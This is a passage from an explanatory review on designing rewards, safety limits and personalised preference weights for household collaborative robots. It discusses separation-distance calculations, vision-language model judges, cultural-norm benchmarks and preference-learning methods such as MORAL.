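$$S_p=1.034+0.05+0.098+0.01\approx1.19\text{ metres}.$$

Most of this distance comes from the person's possible movement, so slowing the robot helps mainly by shortening the time it needs to stop. Even a small delay can make the distance too short. In COVR's example, a sensor at 1.85 metres is far enough away if the robot stops in 0.49 seconds, but the test fails if it takes 0.53 seconds.

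Partners at a kitchen table are usually less than 1.19 metres apart, so a robot that relied on separation alone would hardly ever move. Bricher and Müller therefore combine two of the methods, so that their robot moves fast when the person is far away and slows to a speed that meets the contact limits when she comes near.

### Why a penalty differs from a limit

A designer could instead put safety into the reward, as a penalty for collisions. Suppose that reaching past the person's hand saves $s$ seconds but has a probability $p$ of hitting her. Each second saved is worth $v$ points and a collision costs $c$ points. On average, the shortcut increases the robot's reward whenever

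$$vs>pc.$$

With $v=1$, $c=100$ and $s=2$, the robot takes every shortcut with a collision risk below 2%. If the risk is 1% and there are 20 such shortcuts a day, it hits her about once every five days and still earns more reward than a robot that waits. Raising the penalty to $c=1{,}000$ lowers the acceptable risk to 0.2%. But dividing both sides of the inequality by $pv$ gives $s/p>c/v$, so the robot still accepts collisions if it saves more than 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, for each one.

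The risk the robot accepts also changes when the designer adjusts other parts of the reward. If users find the robot slow and she doubles the value of each second saved, the robot will accept twice the risk to save the same amount of time, even though she has not changed the safety term.

When a reward is learned from comparisons, nobody chooses $c$. Suppose a judge prefers a safe episode to an otherwise identical one with a collision 99 times out of 100. The Bradley-Terry formula turns this into a gap of 4.6 points. Suppose the judge also prefers the faster of two teams 73% of the time when they finish ten seconds apart. That is a gap of 1 point, so each second is worth 0.1 points. Under the learned reward, saving 46 seconds then makes up for a collision. The 4.6-point gap again reflects the judge's consistency, which is a poor guide to how bad an injury is.

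A limit removes the dangerous action from the choice. The robot solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]\quad\text{with}\quad a_t\in A_{\text{safe}}(s_t)\ \text{at every step},$$

where $A_{\text{safe}}(s_t)$ contains only the actions that meet the limit in state $s_t$. These might be movements that keep the separation distance, or movements slow enough to meet the contact limits. Stopping has to remain possible at every moment, or the robot could run out of permitted actions.

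For example, a fast reach past her hand might earn 5 points, a slow reach 3 and waiting 0. If the fast reach breaks the limit, the robot chooses the slow one, and it would do the same if the fast reach earned 5,000. The limit has to apply during training as well, because the robot then tries actions whose consequences it hasn't learned. A weaker approach caps the expected number of collisions per episode. This prevents the robot from exceeding the cap to work faster, but it may still cause as many collisions as the cap allows.

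A guarantee of this kind holds only if its assumptions are true. The calculated distance may be too short if the person lunges for a falling glass at 3 metres a second, or if the sensor fails. But an engineer can list these assumptions and test most of them before anyone uses the robot, which she can't do for a neural network's learned estimate of danger.

### Can a vision-language model see a collision?

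The limit needs a sensor, and the penalty needs a way to recognise collisions. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* tested whether vision-language models could serve either purpose. Its benchmark, TouchSafeBench, contains 2,940 simulated episodes in which a robot follows a person around a home or moves objects in the same room. The correct answers come from the simulator's record of every contact, not from anyone's judgement.

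The models received three moments from each episode. In one task, they had to classify the robot as safe, touching the surroundings or touching the person. In the other, they had to predict whether it was about to hit something, usually within a second. Each task had 450 clips, divided equally among the three answers.

The table gives results for ordinary colour images from four cameras. The scores are macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the three answers. F1 combines the share of real cases the model found with the share of its reports that were right. Random guessing would score about 33. A false alarm is a warning about a clip in which the robot and the person came within 1.5 metres of each other but the robot hit nothing.

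| | Recognising contact | Predicting contact | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.2 | 47.5 | 74% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.2 | 48.9 | 70% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 46.3 | 40.8 | 34% |
| Human expert | 74.1 | 75.3 | 22% |

The models answered correctly for only 39% of collisions with the person and 21% of collisions with the surroundings, averaged over models and input types. In one case, a wall filled the view of the camera on the robot's gripper, but the model discounted it because the robot's body was behind the camera. Models also didn't label an event a collision unless they could see one object overlapping or deforming another.

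Depth images, which show how far away each point is, did not reliably help. The models were not given a way to relate those distances to the exact position of the robot's body. An overhead map of both partners' movements cut false alarms to between 6% and 34% but made the models worse at recognising contact.

The researchers also tested GPT-5.5 on real recordings of a robot among people, where it had to distinguish safe moments from approaches to within a metre. It was right 52% of the time, which is about chance. Its answers nearly always followed from its own estimates of distance and movement, and the rule it applied to them was evidently sensible, but the estimates correlated at only 0.24 with the motion-capture measurements.

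The human expert's score is also too low for a safety system. With only the cameras on the robot's arm and the person's head, the expert was poor at recognising contact with the surroundings, because the cameras did not show the robot's whole body and a light touch leaves no visible trace. The expert was a single person who always answered with fewer cameras first, so practice may explain part of the improvement with four cameras. Newer models may score higher, but no model can detect a contact that the images do not show, whereas a force sensor in the robot's arm can.

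These errors also affect a learned penalty. In the earlier example, suppose the judge detects only 39% of collisions and otherwise picks either episode at random. It then prefers the safe episode in about 69% of comparisons. The gap shrinks from 4.6 points to 0.8, and the robot will accept a collision to save eight seconds. The 39% comes from short simulated clips and is only a rough guide, but missed collisions make the learned penalty smaller in any setting.

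### The cost of a slow answer

A model used as a safety check on a moving robot must also respond quickly. *HRIBench* (Shi, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured the accuracy and delay of 11 vision-language models. Its 1,000 questions covered gestures and gaze, ambiguous instructions, the positions of people and objects, routes through a crowd, and recognising individuals.

The most accurate model, OpenAI's o3, answered 50% of the questions correctly, excluding those about recognising individuals. It took almost 42 seconds per question. Human experts scored between 90% and 98% in each area. On questions about the positions of people, robots and objects, o3 scored 42%, while the random baseline scored 43%. Models often confused left with right or failed to work out what the person could see. The comparison with human experts slightly favours the experts, because each answered a whole set of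 questions and could learn from earlier ones.

Gemini 1.5 Pro offered the best compromise between accuracy and speed, with 40% accuracy and a delay of 2.66 seconds. If the robot in the worked example had to wait for its answer, the person could move another 4.3 metres and the robot another 1.3, so the separation distance would have to grow from 1.19 to about 6.8 metres. The fastest model took 0.51 seconds, which would raise the distance to only about 2.3 metres, but it was right just 10% of the time.

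All these models are now old, and both speed and accuracy have probably improved. But a low average delay would not be enough. Bricher and Müller explain that safety standards for control systems require engineers to validate the *worst-case* response time, including faults and delays in communication. A model that usually answers in a tenth of a second but occasionally takes three seconds must therefore be treated as taking three seconds.

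Delay hardly matters when the model judges recordings, because nobody is standing next to the robot waiting for the answer. A model that takes 42 seconds to compare two episodes is slow but usable.

### Preferences above a safety controller

*Text2Interaction* (Thumm, Agia and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model for preferences and a separate controller for physical safety. In its main example, a person asks a robot arm to hand her a screwdriver so that she can comfortably take the handle. GPT-4 turns the request into a sequence of skills, such as picking up and handing over, and writes a short program for each skill that estimates how likely she is to approve of a movement. GPT-4 can also choose the safety controller's settings from a prepared list.

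A planner then searches for the movements $a_t$ with the highest

$$\prod_t Q_t(s_t,a_t)\,F_t(s_t,a_t).$$

$Q_t$ is the estimated probability that the robot can carry out the skill, and $F_t$ is the program's estimate that the person will like it. Many other methods add the two. The following invented numbers show why adding them can go wrong.

| Plan | Can the robot do it? | Will she like it? | Sum | Product |
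|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer the tip of the screwdriver | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Grip the very end of the tip and offer the handle | 0.10 | 0.98 | 1.08 | 0.10 |
| Grip the rod and offer the handle | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.05 | 0.28 |

Adding the two scores ranks a grip that will almost certainly fail above the plan that is reasonable on both counts. Multiplying them reverses the ranking, but a high score can still offset a low one unless the low score is zero, so the controller has to guarantee physical safety.

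The controller has three modes, designed to comply with the ISO rules. One stops the robot before any contact, another allows slow contact, and the third keeps contact forces low by letting the arm yield. The prepared settings for beginners, intermediate users and experts limit the robot's speed on contact to 0.05, 0.15 and 0.2 metres a second. GPT-4 can only pick from these options, so it cannot set a higher speed limit.

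The robot could still pick the wrong control mode. Thumm and colleagues consider a user who doesn't want the screwdriver's tip to hit her. The robot could use the mode that stops before contact, or it could use one that allows contact and rely on the generated program to keep the tip pointing away. In the second case, her protection from the tip depends on a preference. The experiments did not test this choice, because the researchers fixed the controller's settings in advance or let the participants choose them.

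Eighteen people, 16 of them with experience in robotics, took the screwdriver from a real robot. Half chose the intermediate setting and half the expert one, so nobody chose the slowest. They compared a version based only on whether the handover would succeed with one that also followed the instruction about the handle. Seventeen of the 18 preferred the second, and they rated it more comfortable and trustworthy. Fifteen agreed that the system took their preferences into account. When they gave their own instructions, 12 preferred the robot's resulting behaviour to its behaviour under the standard instruction.

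Participants chose their safety setting before they compared the two versions, so the difference in comfort came from how the robot offered the tool. This is direct evidence that someone's comfort can improve without any change in the physical limits. However, the sample provides little evidence about people who are nervous around robots, and a robot that ignores the handle is a weak baseline.

Thumm and colleagues tested 15 object-arrangement tasks in simulation. GPT-4 wrote working programs in all 45 trials. The robot succeeded at least about as often as it did with the alternatives, and it followed the instructions much better. Vague requests and requests unlike the examples in the prompt, such as folding a sheet of paper, caused trouble. Each query took about 29 seconds, which is acceptable before a handover but too slow to use during one.

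### What a judge can add within the limits

There is a good case for also keeping a learned safety term, because a robot with only a hard limit has no incentive to stay clear of it. It may rush towards the person until the controller stops it, wait for her to move and rush forward again. Nobody gets hurt, but each stop interrupts the work and may startle her. A judge that gives such episodes low scores could teach the robot to take a wider path or wait. If the judge is wrong, the robot becomes slower or more irritating, but the hard limit still protects the person.

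A foundation-model judge could also help the robot learn to keep out of the way, by assessing whether a close approach served the task. Because these models estimate distances poorly, the designer should give the judge measured distances.

A model may also recognise hazards that the engineer did not list, such as a pan that has just come off the stove. The robot can use this information safely if the model is only able to tighten the limit:

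$$v_{\max}=\min(v_{\text{certified}},\,v_{\text{model}}).$$

If the certified speed is 0.2 metres a second and the model suggests 0.05 because the robot is carrying a knife, the robot slows to 0.05. If the model suggests 1.0, the robot stays at 0.2. The certified speed must already be safe for everything the robot is allowed to carry, since the model may fail to recognise the knife.

Learned vision might eventually become part of the safety guarantee. Bricher and Müller used neural networks to locate a worker's body parts, so that the robot slowed down only as much as necessary. This shortened a task by up to 15% compared with conventional safety equipment. They stress that this was a feasibility study, not a certified safety system.

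A robot that keeps learning is also harder to validate. COVR's protocol requires a new validation after any change to the robot's program, because the program often includes the safety settings. A policy that learns from new verdicts every week would therefore need revalidating every week. The practical solution is to keep the safety controller separate from the policy, lock it, and test it with the fastest movements and heaviest loads that any policy could request.

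The person may want the robot to move more slowly than the limits require, or to stay out of the kitchen while she carries something hot. A foundation-model judge can only estimate these preferences from recordings, and they may differ between two people at the same table.

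## Whose idea of a good partner should the reward express?

A reward function learned from pooled judgements gives every user the same partner, even if they want different ones. Suppose 60% of people want a robot to work in silence and 40% want it to talk. If a designer fits one reward to all their comparisons, the Bradley-Terry formula makes the reward for silence 0.41 higher than the reward for talking. It would give the same gap if every user were almost indifferent and chose silence 60% of the time. In both cases, a robot that maximises the reward is silent with everybody. If the judgements come from a foundation model, they may favour silence every time, and the data would then show no disagreement at all.

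In a single short encounter, the 40% lose little. But a household robot will repeat the mistake hundreds of times with the same person.

### How partners differ

In *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration* (Arreghini, Iani and colleagues, 2026), 18 people built a seven-layer tower of coloured blocks from memory. They worked alone, with a robot that helped only on request, and with one that brought blocks and signalled mistakes unasked. The robot's help made the task take longer, yet 12 of the 18 preferred the robot that took the initiative and 14 found it the most useful. A reward for finishing quickly would have ranked working alone first. A reward for taking the initiative would have suited two thirds of this group, but with so few participants the true share could be between about 44% and 84%.

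*Analyzing Reluctance to Ask for Help When Cooperating With Robots* (2025) found a more even split among 20 participants. When the assistant was a person, 14 preferred to ask for help and six preferred to get it without asking. When the assistant was a robot, 11 liked the idea of asking and 11 liked the idea of active help, so at least two liked both. This is another sign that a judge may need different standards for human and robot partners.

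The participants also disagreed about what counts as good help. Seven preferred hints over complete help, and five wanted the robot to point at the right piece instead of fetching it. Nine worried about help that comes too quickly, and five about help that never stops. Someone who asks for a hint wants to do the thinking herself, so her preference is also about how to share the work, in a way that counting each partner's actions would not capture.

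Experience and confidence may explain some of these differences. In *When May I Help You?* (2026), people worked through an escape room in a group with a robot. Participants who were introverted, or new to robots or escape rooms, tended to prefer a proactive robot that led the conversation and offered ideas, while extroverted and experienced participants tended to prefer a reactive one. The pattern is tentative, but it suggests that the same remark from a robot can reassure one partner and annoy another.

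Partners also work at different speeds. *Designing for Difference* (2025) asked observers to assess collaborations that varied the robot's behaviour and the person's physical characteristics. The observers seemed to think that the version designed for maximum fluency had disadvantages for older people that the benefit of a direct handover did not outweigh. The robot may not have matched the person's usual pace. These were observers' opinions, and older people might resent a robot that slows down because of their age.

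### A general norm as the default

On its first day in a home, a robot knows nothing about the person it works with and has to start from a general idea of good teamwork. This is reasonable where people mostly agree. Few people want a robot to pull a plate out of their hands, and the robot should also avoid doing this to a visitor who has never given it feedback.

Foundation models look like a good source of such defaults because they predict Americans' average ratings of everyday behaviour well. But we can't tell from an accurate average how much an individual's ratings differ from it, and the models may be less accurate about other countries.

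*NormViz* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 3,272 pairs of images from 16 countries. The images in each pair differ in one culturally relevant detail. In a Japanese example, a guest's gift is a plate with either three or four fish on it. Four is offensive because the Japanese word for it sounds like the word for death. The model must label each image as culturally meaningful, offensive or neutral, and a pair counts as correct only if both labels are right.

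Gemini 3 Flash did best, getting 25.3% of pairs right, and GPT-5.2 got 22.7%. Random labels would get 11%. Models did worst on countries in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and South-East Asia, and comparatively well on Western Europe, Argentina and Brazil. When the researchers replaced the images with written descriptions, GPT-5.2's score rose to 45.3%. Poor vision therefore explains part of the failure, but the model still got more than half the pairs wrong even with an accurate description of the scene.

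Some of these errors, such as confusing a meaningful gift with a neutral one, would matter little for a robot. Mistakes about offence are more serious, and the best models were worse at recognising offensive behaviour than meaningful behaviour. But the norms mostly concern gifts, meals, greetings and festivals, so the results are only indirect evidence about shared work. Yerukola and colleagues also kept only pairs on which most of the three local annotators agreed, which leaves out cases where people in the same country disagree.

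In *VideoNorms*, Varimalla, Xu and colleagues (2025) found a similar bias with clips from American and Chinese television. Seven open-weight video models did worse on Chinese norms than on American ones, especially at predicting when someone was following a norm. The models were also worse at citing nonverbal evidence for their answers than verbal evidence, and most of the evidence at a laundry table is nonverbal.

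More training data can make a judge better on average but worse for some users. After training on about 64,000 generated images with explanations, a small model's score on the image pairs rose from 14.9% to 27.7%. The largest gains, of 15 to 25 points, were in the regions where models had been weakest, but its score for Argentina fell by 11.5 points, which a designer who looked only at the average would miss.

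Telling the judge which country the robot is in wouldn't settle the question either, because two people who share a kitchen may still disagree about who should wash up.

### Following the individual

If the robot mainly serves one person, it seems natural to let her preferences decide. *DegustaBot* (Newman, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) makes this case for setting a table. A robot could follow the traditional rules of Western table setting and still not satisfy the person eating there, so the system uses a vision-language model to estimate how that particular person would arrange the table.

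A table setting is easier to personalise than teamwork because each person's finished arrangement shows what she likes. Preferences about a partner can be harder to act on. The study of reluctance to ask for help found that hesitation harmed performance and the participants' experience. Someone may prefer to ask for help but still struggle on alone. Preferences can also affect other people, as when one flatmate wants the robot to tidy the other's desk.

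The easiest way to personalise a judge is to put the person's preference in its instructions, for example "this person values her privacy more than speed". *Robot Values* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tested whether models follow such instructions. Its benchmark, RobotValues, has 8,707 household scenes and 59,612 possible robot actions. In one scene, there is water on the hallway floor and a woman is crouching against the wall, crying. The robot can clean up the water, which serves safety, or try to comfort her, which shows consideration for her feelings, and neither choice is simply correct.

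Language models wrote the scenes, the actions and the imagined reactions of the people affected. A language model then inferred from those reactions which value each action served. An image generator produced a picture of each scene from the robot's viewpoint. Ten vision-language models used in robotics received the picture, some background and the list of actions.

When they could choose freely, the models tended to favour safety and accommodation (fitting in with what people are doing) and to neglect privacy and the protection of sensitive information. Han and colleagues then instructed the models to put a particular value first. When a model's free choice already served that value, it picked a suitable action in 65% to 80% of cases. When the instruction conflicted with its free choice, it did so in 13.4% to 24.6% of cases, compared with about 20% for random choices. A model that ignored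 the instruction and repeated its first choice would score about zero in these conflicting cases, so the instruction evidently had some effect, but it seldom led to a suitable action.

The models did little better when they could correctly identify which value an action served, following a conflicting instruction 15.9% to 29.3% of the time. Such a robot might tidy a person's letters after she tells it to respect her privacy, even if it understands what privacy means.

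This result may not generalise far. Most of the models were small, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may follow instructions better. The correct answers also came from language models. Two of the researchers checked samples of the automatic filtering, but no household members confirmed which action served which value. Training on part of the benchmark also raised one small model's accuracy on conflicting instructions from 18% to 78%, though the test scenes came from the same generator as the training scenes. On a separate set of questions about values, its accuracy rose only from 48.0% to 53.5%.

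### Norms that partners settle as they work

A third view is that partners work out their habits together, so there is no complete preference to discover in advance. Suppose the person always takes the glasses and the robot always takes the plates. The reverse would have been just as good at the start, but once this habit exists, a robot that reaches for a glass is going against it.

In the doctoral thesis *Assistive value alignment using in-situ naturalistic human behaviors*, Newman (2024) argues for learning people's preferences during the task. Researchers usually collect preferences by describing an abstract situation and asking people what they would want. People's answers may differ from what they want while doing the chore, and can't reflect preferences that change because of the collaboration. In one of Newman's examples, a person moves an object that the robot has misplaced, and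 the robot infers, without asking her, that she wants blue objects on the bottom shelf.

In a virtual-reality experiment by Coroiu and colleagues, feedback also reflected people's sense of safety better when they chose when to give it. The 44 participants sorted crates in a workshop while a robot brought and removed them. Participants could answer the question of whether the robot had kept enough distance from others with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For 21 of them, the question appeared after every third crate that the robot took to the conveyor belt. The other 23 opened it whenever they wanted.

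| | Question appears automatically | Participant opens the question |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of answers | 9.2 | 5.2 |
| Share of positive answers | 93% | 78% |
| Approximate negative answers per person | 0.6 | 1.2 |

People who chose when to answer gave fewer answers but about twice as many complaints. The groups differed by an estimated 1.0, on the statistical model's scale, in how closely their answers matched the safety they later reported, but the size of this difference is very uncertain (95% credible interval 0.13 to 1.9). Mental workload did not clearly differ between the groups.

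The automatic question came just after the robot completed a delivery, which may have encouraged approval. The robots also stopped automatically within a metre of anyone, so participants could reasonably call the distance sufficient even if they disliked it. The researchers excluded four other people who gave no feedback. A household robot will also have users who give no feedback, and it can't treat their silence as approval. The experiment didn't train a robot on the answers, so it doesn't show how much better the robot would have behaved.

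The scoping review in the same paper shows how researchers have collected feedback. It searched the Scopus database for work from 2020 to 2025, and two reviewers screened each record. Of the 20 publications included, seven used preferences and seven used ratings, with two using both. Four used corrections, one used demonstrations and three combined several formats. The review also warns that the options people are shown can strongly affect which one they prefer. For example, if the robot talks constantly in both episodes, a person can't show that they wanted silence by choosing between them.

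A fixed reward function could still capture such norms. A designer could reward the robot for following whatever arrangement the partners have reached, provided that the state includes their history. For example, "help only when she asks" is a fixed rule that produces different behaviour from day to day. But the designer would have to foresee which kinds of arrangement people might make, and the robot would have to recognise them. For most purposes, keeping the norms fixed and letting their importance change is more practical.

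### Shared norms with personal weights

A weighted sum of separate rewards for each norm also offers a way to combine a general judge with individual preferences:

$$R=w_1R_{\text{fluency}}+w_2R_{\text{equitability}}+w_3R_{\text{efficiency}}.$$

The foundation-model judge supplies the three rewards, which are the same for everyone. The robot learns each person's weights from that person's own comparisons. The safety controller handles physical safety separately from the weighted sum, so those comparisons cannot weaken it.

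Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, describe a way to learn such weights. The robot starts with a probability for every possible set of weights $w$. It shows the person two episodes, and her answer $q$ changes the probabilities by Bayes' rule:

$$P(w\mid q)\propto P(w)\,P(q\mid w).$$

The last term comes from the same Bradley-Terry formula that fits a reward to a judge's verdicts.

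This example shows one update from two episodes, using invented numbers. In the first episode, the robot takes over most of the table-clearing, and the judge scores the episode 7 for fluency, 3 for equitability and 9 for efficiency. In the second, the partners split the work evenly but take longer, and the scores are 5, 8 and 5. For simplicity, the robot considers only three sets of weights, which it initially treats as equally likely.

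| What matters most to her | Weights for fluency, equitability, efficiency | Chance that she picks the even split | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 27% | 33% | 21% |
| Equitability | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 86% | 33% | 68% |
| Efficiency | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 14% | 33% | 11% |

If equitability matters most to her, the takeover is worth $0.2\times7+0.6\times3+0.2\times9=5.0$ and the even split is worth 6.8. The gap of 1.8 gives an 86% chance that she picks the even split. When she does pick it, the robot multiplies each starting probability by the chance in its row and rescales the results to add up to 1.

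The average weights are now about 0.28, 0.47 and 0.24. Compared with equal weights, they lower the takeover's score from 6.3 to 5.6 and raise the even split's from 6.0 to 6.4, so one answer has reversed the robot's ranking.

One wrong answer can also skew the estimate. If she had picked the takeover by mistake, the probability that equitability matters most would have dropped to 8%. Two correct answers about similar pairs would then bring it back to 60%. It therefore makes sense to change the robot's behaviour gradually and to let her see and undo the change.

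The choice of question also matters. If one episode is better than the other on all three norms, it would win under any of the weights, so asking which is better would teach the robot little. Peschl and colleagues have the program look for pairs of episodes where either answer would rule out many of the remaining possible weights.

They tested the method in two simulated grid worlds. In one, the agent had to bring lost people to safety but also earned a reward for staying at a fire extinguisher. The simulated user wanted everyone saved first. After 10 comparisons, the agent consistently saved everyone but spent less time on the fire, and after 25 it closely matched the user's priorities. The method of Christiano and colleagues, which learns a single reward from comparisons alone, received 1,000 comparisons. It saved about as many people but scored only 12 for fighting the fire, compared with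 40 for the new method. The comparison favoured the new method, which also had the written reward for the fire and 50 demonstrations of saving people.

A program gave all the answers, and real people are less consistent. In the second grid world, the learned priorities became clearly less accurate when one answer in ten was random. But even with three random answers in ten, well-chosen questions did slightly better than randomly chosen questions with perfect answers.

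In another of their tests, shared norms restrained a personal preference. Two simulated experts, one who helped people and one who cleaned, both avoided breaking vases. The researchers then gave the agent 25 comparisons that always favoured breaking more vases. It still broke fewer as training went on, because both learned rewards discouraged breakage and the weights could not be negative. Similarly, if every norm's reward gives a low score to blocking the person's way, no choice of weights can make blocking attractive. This protection fails if even one of the rewards has learned to score blocking highly.

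### What the weights cannot express

A weighted sum can't represent every reasonable preference. Suppose the robot has three plans for sharing the work.

| Plan | Equitability | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Robot does nearly everything | 0 | 10 |
| Strictly equal shares | 10 | 0 |
| Robot does somewhat more | 4 | 4 |

Someone may well prefer the third plan because it avoids both extremes. But if the two weights add up to 1, that plan always scores 4, while the better of the other two always scores at least 5. The robot will therefore never choose the third plan, however much questioning it does. A designer could add a minimum for each norm, so that the robot considers only plans that score at least 3 on both.

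Personal weights also can't fix a norm that the judge misinterprets. If the judge scores equal effort as fair but a user thinks the stronger partner should do more, a higher weight on equitability makes the robot worse for her. The same problem arises if the judge labels a polite gesture from her culture as a refusal. She would need a way to correct how the judge defines fairness, as well as how much weight fairness gets.

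### From words to weights

Comparing videos takes effort, and people often know what they want to change. *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that turns spoken or written wishes into weights on a mobile robot's objectives. A vision-language model describes the scene, including the type of room and whether anyone is present. A language model turns a wish such as "keep clear of my path" into a rule for that kind of situation and stores it in plain words. Another language model reads the scene description and the rules, then sets weights between 0 and 1 for efficiency, distance from objects, distance from people and speed.

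The navigation policy takes these weights as an input and was trained in advance across different weights, so the robot can change its style without further training. The three language and vision steps take about 19 seconds in total, during which the robot keeps driving with the old weights. Users cannot remove the requirements to reach the goal and avoid collisions.

In one study, 24 people described how a robot should move through pictured rooms, then rated the rules that two language models had written from their wishes. The two models' rules scored 6.35 and 6.08 on a seven-point scale for how easy they were to interpret. No robot drove with the resulting weights during the study, so the ratings show only that people approved of the text.

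The researchers tested the behaviour in an office, a kitchen and a supermarket, with five runs in each. The request to keep away from people worked in all three. The kitchen results also show that a weight can have side effects. The times in the last column are estimates based on the average path length and speed.

| Request in the kitchen | Distance from the person | Path length | Speed | Approximate time |
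|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.42 m | 3.26 m | 0.24 m/s | 14 s |
| Keep away from people | 2.01 m | 3.88 m | 0.09 m/s | 43 s |
| Be efficient | 1.94 m | 2.96 m | 0.09 m/s | 33 s |

The robot asked to be efficient took the shortest path but needed more than twice as long as the robot given no request. The system treats efficiency as a short path, and the language model may have changed the other weights too. Someone who asked the robot to hurry would be disappointed, although the stored rule might look right to her. A robot partner should therefore show people the behaviour their words produce and let them compare it with the robot's earlier behaviour.

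Sethuraman and colleagues note that the system can fail if the vision model misses a person or detects one who isn't there. It can also have trouble when a new wish contradicts a stored rule. The language model currently replaces the old rule, but the researchers think the robot should ask the user instead.

In a shared home, a second person may contradict the first person's rule, and deleting that rule would favour whoever spoke last. The robot could keep separate weights for each person, but when both are at the table it still has to choose one plan. If one wants to finish quickly and the other wants to do her share, averaging their weights may favour whoever has the stronger preferences, while protecting the less satisfied partner may slow everyone down. The household members would have to agree on how to combine their preferences, because this can't be learned from either person's comparisons.
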